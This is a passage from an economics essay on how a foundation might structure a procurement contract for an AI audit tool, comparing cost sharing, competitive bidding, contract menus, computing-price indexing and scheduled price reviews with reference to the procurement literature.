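There is evidence that contractors respond to such incentives. Lewis and Bajari, in *Moral Hazard, Incentive Contracts and Risk*, used daily records of planned and actual working hours on Minnesota highway projects and found that contractors adjusted their effort to suit their contracts. Those contracts rewarded speed, so the finding is only weak evidence of how hard a software developer would try to save money.

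### Whose costs are they?

To share costs, the foundation has to know what they are. Oxera's *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018) describes how regulators can't tell whether a monopoly's costs are high because of its circumstances or because its managers haven't tried hard. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole's *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms* (1986) combines both kinds of hidden information in a single model, in which the regulator sees only the final cost.

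With software, even the final cost is hard to verify. The engineers who build the audit tool may also work on the developer's commercial products, using the same code and computing account. If the developer records $10 million of salaries from another product as audit tool costs, it collects another $5 million when s is 0.5. Under a fixed price, doing this would not increase its payment.

Governments that share costs employ auditors to decide which expenses count. In the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, a contractor can recover only costs that are "allowable," "reasonable," and "allocable" to the contract, up to the contract's limit. Smaller public bodies struggle to check costs this way. French cities pay private companies to run their buses, and *The Cost of Contract Renegotiation* (Gagnepain, Ivaldi and Martimort, 2012) reports that experts there criticise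 the local authorities for checking costs laxly. The authorities can't easily tell how many buses a network needs or how much fuel each should use. A foundation without engineers would find it at least as hard to tell how many programmers an audit tool needs.

A partial solution is to share only the costs billed by outside suppliers. Suppose the foundation fixes the payment for development and adjusts the total for the whole difference between the computing bill and the expected $40 million. The developer's profit on success is then $80 million at low cost or $40 million at high cost, the same as when the two sides share half of all costs. The foundation would need to check only the computing bills, which the developer should keep in a separate account. But the developer would have no reason to limit its computing, so the foundation might cover only 80 per cent of the difference.

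This works for a start-up that rents its computing power, but much less well for an AI company that owns its data centres, because that company would set the price it charges itself.

### Work that changes after signing

The case for sharing costs is stronger when the buyer expects to change its requirements. *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (Bajari and Tadelis, 2001) models a buyer who decides how much to spend on a detailed specification, knowing that any gaps will have to be settled later. A fixed price gives the contractor the strongest incentive to cut costs, but each change requires a new negotiation. Under cost-plus, the contractor makes the change and bills the buyer. The paper concludes that cost-plus is better for more complex projects. An earlier version (Bajari and Tadelis, 1999) also favoured it where finishing quickly is more valuable.

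Bajari and Tadelis seem to contradict McAfee and McMillan, who rule out cost-plus contracts altogether. The results probably differ because only Bajari and Tadelis count the cost of arguing about changes.

Adapting a contract after it is signed can be expensive. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated that adaptation costs in highway paving contracts averaged about 10 per cent of the winning bid, much more than the distortions from hidden information and weak competition. Their later work on Californian highways, quoted in *Auctions versus negotiations*, estimated that renegotiation costs between 55 cents and about $2 for every dollar of change. Paving a road is much easier to specify than auditing an AI model, so these figures may well be too low for the audit tool.

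Private owners behave roughly as the theory predicts. *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) examined non-residential building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. Private owners negotiated 44 per cent of their contracts and put only 18 per cent out to open bidding. They were more likely to negotiate complicated projects, and negotiated contracts tended to go to larger, more experienced firms. Public bodies put 97 per cent of their projects out to competitive bidding, largely because the rules favour it. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis suspect that complex public projects suffer as a result, but their data don't show whether a different method would have made any of the buildings cheaper.

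The audit tool will need changes every time AI companies release models that behave in new ways. The foundation could therefore pay a fixed price for the tool described in the original specification and share the cost of later changes. The developer would still have a reason to build the tool cheaply, and the two sides wouldn't need to negotiate a new price for every update. Federal buyers have less freedom. According to the Congressional Research Service, they can't use cost reimbursement for commercial items, which might include a finished audit tool.

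### Asking developers to bid

The foundation could also try to discover the developer's costs without looking at its accounts, by making a low offer and raising it if nobody accepts. But if it offered $60 million now and $180 million a year later, a lone low-cost developer would wait. If the developer's investors want 25 per cent a year, an extra $120 million next year is worth $96 million today, so the first offer would have to be $156 million for the developer to accept it. Compared with offering $180 million at the start, this would save the foundation $24 million if costs are low and delay the deal by a year if they are high.

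A developer with a rival risks losing the contract if it waits. Suppose several developers can build the tool, and each knows its own costs, which are equally likely to be low or high regardless of the others' costs. The foundation gives the contract to the lowest bidder and pays it the second-lowest bid, up to a limit of $180 million. No bidder gains by exaggerating its costs, because its bid affects only whether it wins, not how much it is paid.

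| Number of bidders | Average payment if the tool works | Chance that the winner has low costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 million | 50 per cent |
| 2 | $150 million | 75 per cent |
| 3 | $120 million | 88 per cent |
| 5 | $82.5 million | 97 per cent |

A second bidder saves the foundation $30 million on average, and a third saves another $30 million. Bulow and Klemperer, whose work Bajari and his co-authors discuss, similarly proved that a simple auction earns a seller more on average than the best possible negotiation with one fewer bidder.

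The extra bidder is hard to find. US federal contracts generally attract few bidders, according to Kang and Miller. Since 1993, French cities have had to put bus contracts out to bid at each renewal, and in most of them only the current operator bids. Few teams could build a good audit tool, and some of them work for the companies whose models would be audited.

Bidding can also select the wrong team. If the developers are guessing at the cost, the lowest bid may come from one who guessed too low and will later ask for more money or give up. If they bid only on the fee they want on top of their costs, the foundation may get an inefficient developer. Bajari and his co-authors point out that efficient contractors often have better offers elsewhere and so ask for a higher fee.

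Bids make more sense after a demonstrator stage. By then the teams know more about their costs, and the foundation has evidence that each team's tool works, so a bad tool is less likely to win on price alone. Bidding is also the best method when a developer has other products. The foundation doesn't have to decide which salaries belong to the audit tool, because a bidder that pads its estimate risks losing the contract.

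### Letting the developer choose its contract

If there is only one developer, the foundation can offer it a choice of contracts that leads it to reveal its costs. For example, the foundation could offer either a fixed $101 million or the developer's audited costs plus $60 million, and pay only if the tool works.

A high-cost developer spends $120 million developing and running the tool, so it would lose money on the fixed price. It chooses reimbursement and receives $180 million, exactly its reservation price. A low-cost developer would make $60 million under reimbursement and $61 million under the fixed price, so it chooses the fixed price. The foundation then pays $101 million instead of $180 million, the developer keeps everything it saves, and nobody has to audit it. Offering both options is worthwhile if a working tool is worth more than about $220 million.

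This kind of menu still depends on the threat of an audit to deter the developer from overstating its costs. If a low-cost developer could include $30 million of other products' costs in its accounts undetected, reimbursement would be worth $90 million to it, and the foundation would have to raise the fixed price to more than $130 million. So the menu suits a developer with a single product much better than a company with many.

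William Rogerson showed that a choice between one fixed price and full reimbursement can do nearly as well as much more complicated menus. When every cost within a range is equally likely, this simple pair captures at least three-quarters of the saving that the best possible menu would make compared with reimbursing everyone. Chu and Sappington found that it can do much worse when the range of costs is wide and high costs are much more likely than low ones. In one such example, it captures less than 20 per cent of the possible saving. Replacing the fixed price with a contract that shares costs raises that to more than 80 per cent, and the revised pair captures at least 73 per cent in every case they analysed mathematically. A funder that thinks the tool will probably be expensive should therefore offer cost sharing instead of a fixed price, alongside full reimbursement.

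Kremer and his co-authors designed a menu of vaccine contracts that differ in quantity. A supplier that reports high costs may get a smaller order, which gives a low-cost supplier less reason to overstate its costs. They concede that the low-cost supplier may still make a large profit, which a critic who later learned its true costs could call a giveaway. Shrinking the high-cost order further would reduce that profit but hurt people who need the vaccine.

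Ordering fewer runs of the audit tool would do little to reduce the overpayment. If the foundation ordered only 10,000 runs from a high-cost developer, it would have to pay $150 million. A low-cost developer would need only $50 million for the same order, so by pretending to have high costs it would collect $100 million more than it needed, compared with $120 million for a full order. The foundation would give up half the audits to reduce the overpayment by $20 million.

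Developers with low costs may not accept less money, although all these menus assume they will. The engineers who could build the tool most cheaply are also the ones AI companies most want to hire. *Menus of Linear Contracts in Procurement with Type-Dependent Reservation Utility* (Evans, 2010) studies suppliers whose alternatives depend on their quality, and finds that a menu of simple cost-sharing contracts achieves the best result only if those alternatives vary with quality in the right way. A foundation that knows its best candidate has a good job offer should consider matching it before designing a menu.

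### Following the price of computing

Some of the developer's costs depend on the price of computing, which most developers can't control. The contract can tie the price of a run to a published index of computing prices. Suppose each run's price includes $2,000 for computing. If the index doubles, the price rises by $2,000, and if the index halves, the price falls by $1,000. A developer that finds a way to use less computing keeps the whole saving, because the index doesn't change. Nobody has to examine its accounts, which makes indexing a good choice for a company that sells several products.

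US federal buyers can use price adjustments of this kind even in sealed bidding, where cost reimbursement isn't allowed. Frontier's price-matching clause also changes the price automatically, but it can only lower the price to match a cheaper sale, whereas an index can protect the developer too.

An outside organisation could regularly measure what it costs to run a fixed set of test conversations on the leading models of the day. That cost would be a better index than the list price of a token, which can fall while the cost of a task rises. The developer mustn't be able to influence the index, so the developer can't be an AI company that sells the models in it.

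An index can't correct a mistake about how much computing an audit needs. In the example, a low-cost run uses 500 conversations and a high-cost run uses 1,500, at about the same price per conversation, so the index would be the same for both. The foundation can narrow the uncertainty about how much computing is needed by settling the required error rate before it sets the price.

### Reviewing the price

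A scheduled review would let both sides correct the price once they know what the tool costs. But suppose they hold the review after two years, when the developer has supplied 8,000 runs, and the foundation insists on paying only the running cost from then on. The developer would do as badly as if a better tool had arrived. Under the falling price, it would lose $11 million on average over all four outcomes, including failure, so a developer that expected the foundation to do this would not sign.

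This is the hold-up problem again, now created by the contract itself. The review can also favor the developer. If the foundation has no other supplier, the developer can demand more than its costs justify, as Boeing did with NASA.

Even if the reviewer is fair, developers who expect the foundation to take away any savings they reveal have a reason to put off finding savings until the review is over.

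French bus contracts, which the law requires cities to renew every five years, give some idea of who gains from regular renewal. Gagnepain and his co-authors fitted a model to data from 49 networks between 1987 and 2001. They estimated that if cities could commit for longer, operators would gain about €8.2 million and taxpayers would pay about €8 million more. So regular renewal seems to favour the buyer. But the cities own most of the buses, so operators have little investment to lose, and the model leaves out hold-up. It can't show how a review would affect a developer that had put $60 million of its own money into a tool.

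A review is safer if it covers only running costs. In the example, the foundation could treat $2,000 of each run's price as the allowance for these costs and reset that part after two years to match the developer's computing bills. Over the remaining 12,000 runs, a low-cost developer would receive $12 million less than without the review, and a high-cost one $12 million more. The gap between their profits would narrow from $80 million to $56 million, and the part of the price that repays development would not change.

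The contract should also name an independent reviewer and keep the old price in force until the reviewer decides, so that neither side gains by refusing to agree. If a reviewer can't separate the tool's computing costs from those of the developer's other products, the two sides are better off tying the price to an index, with no review.
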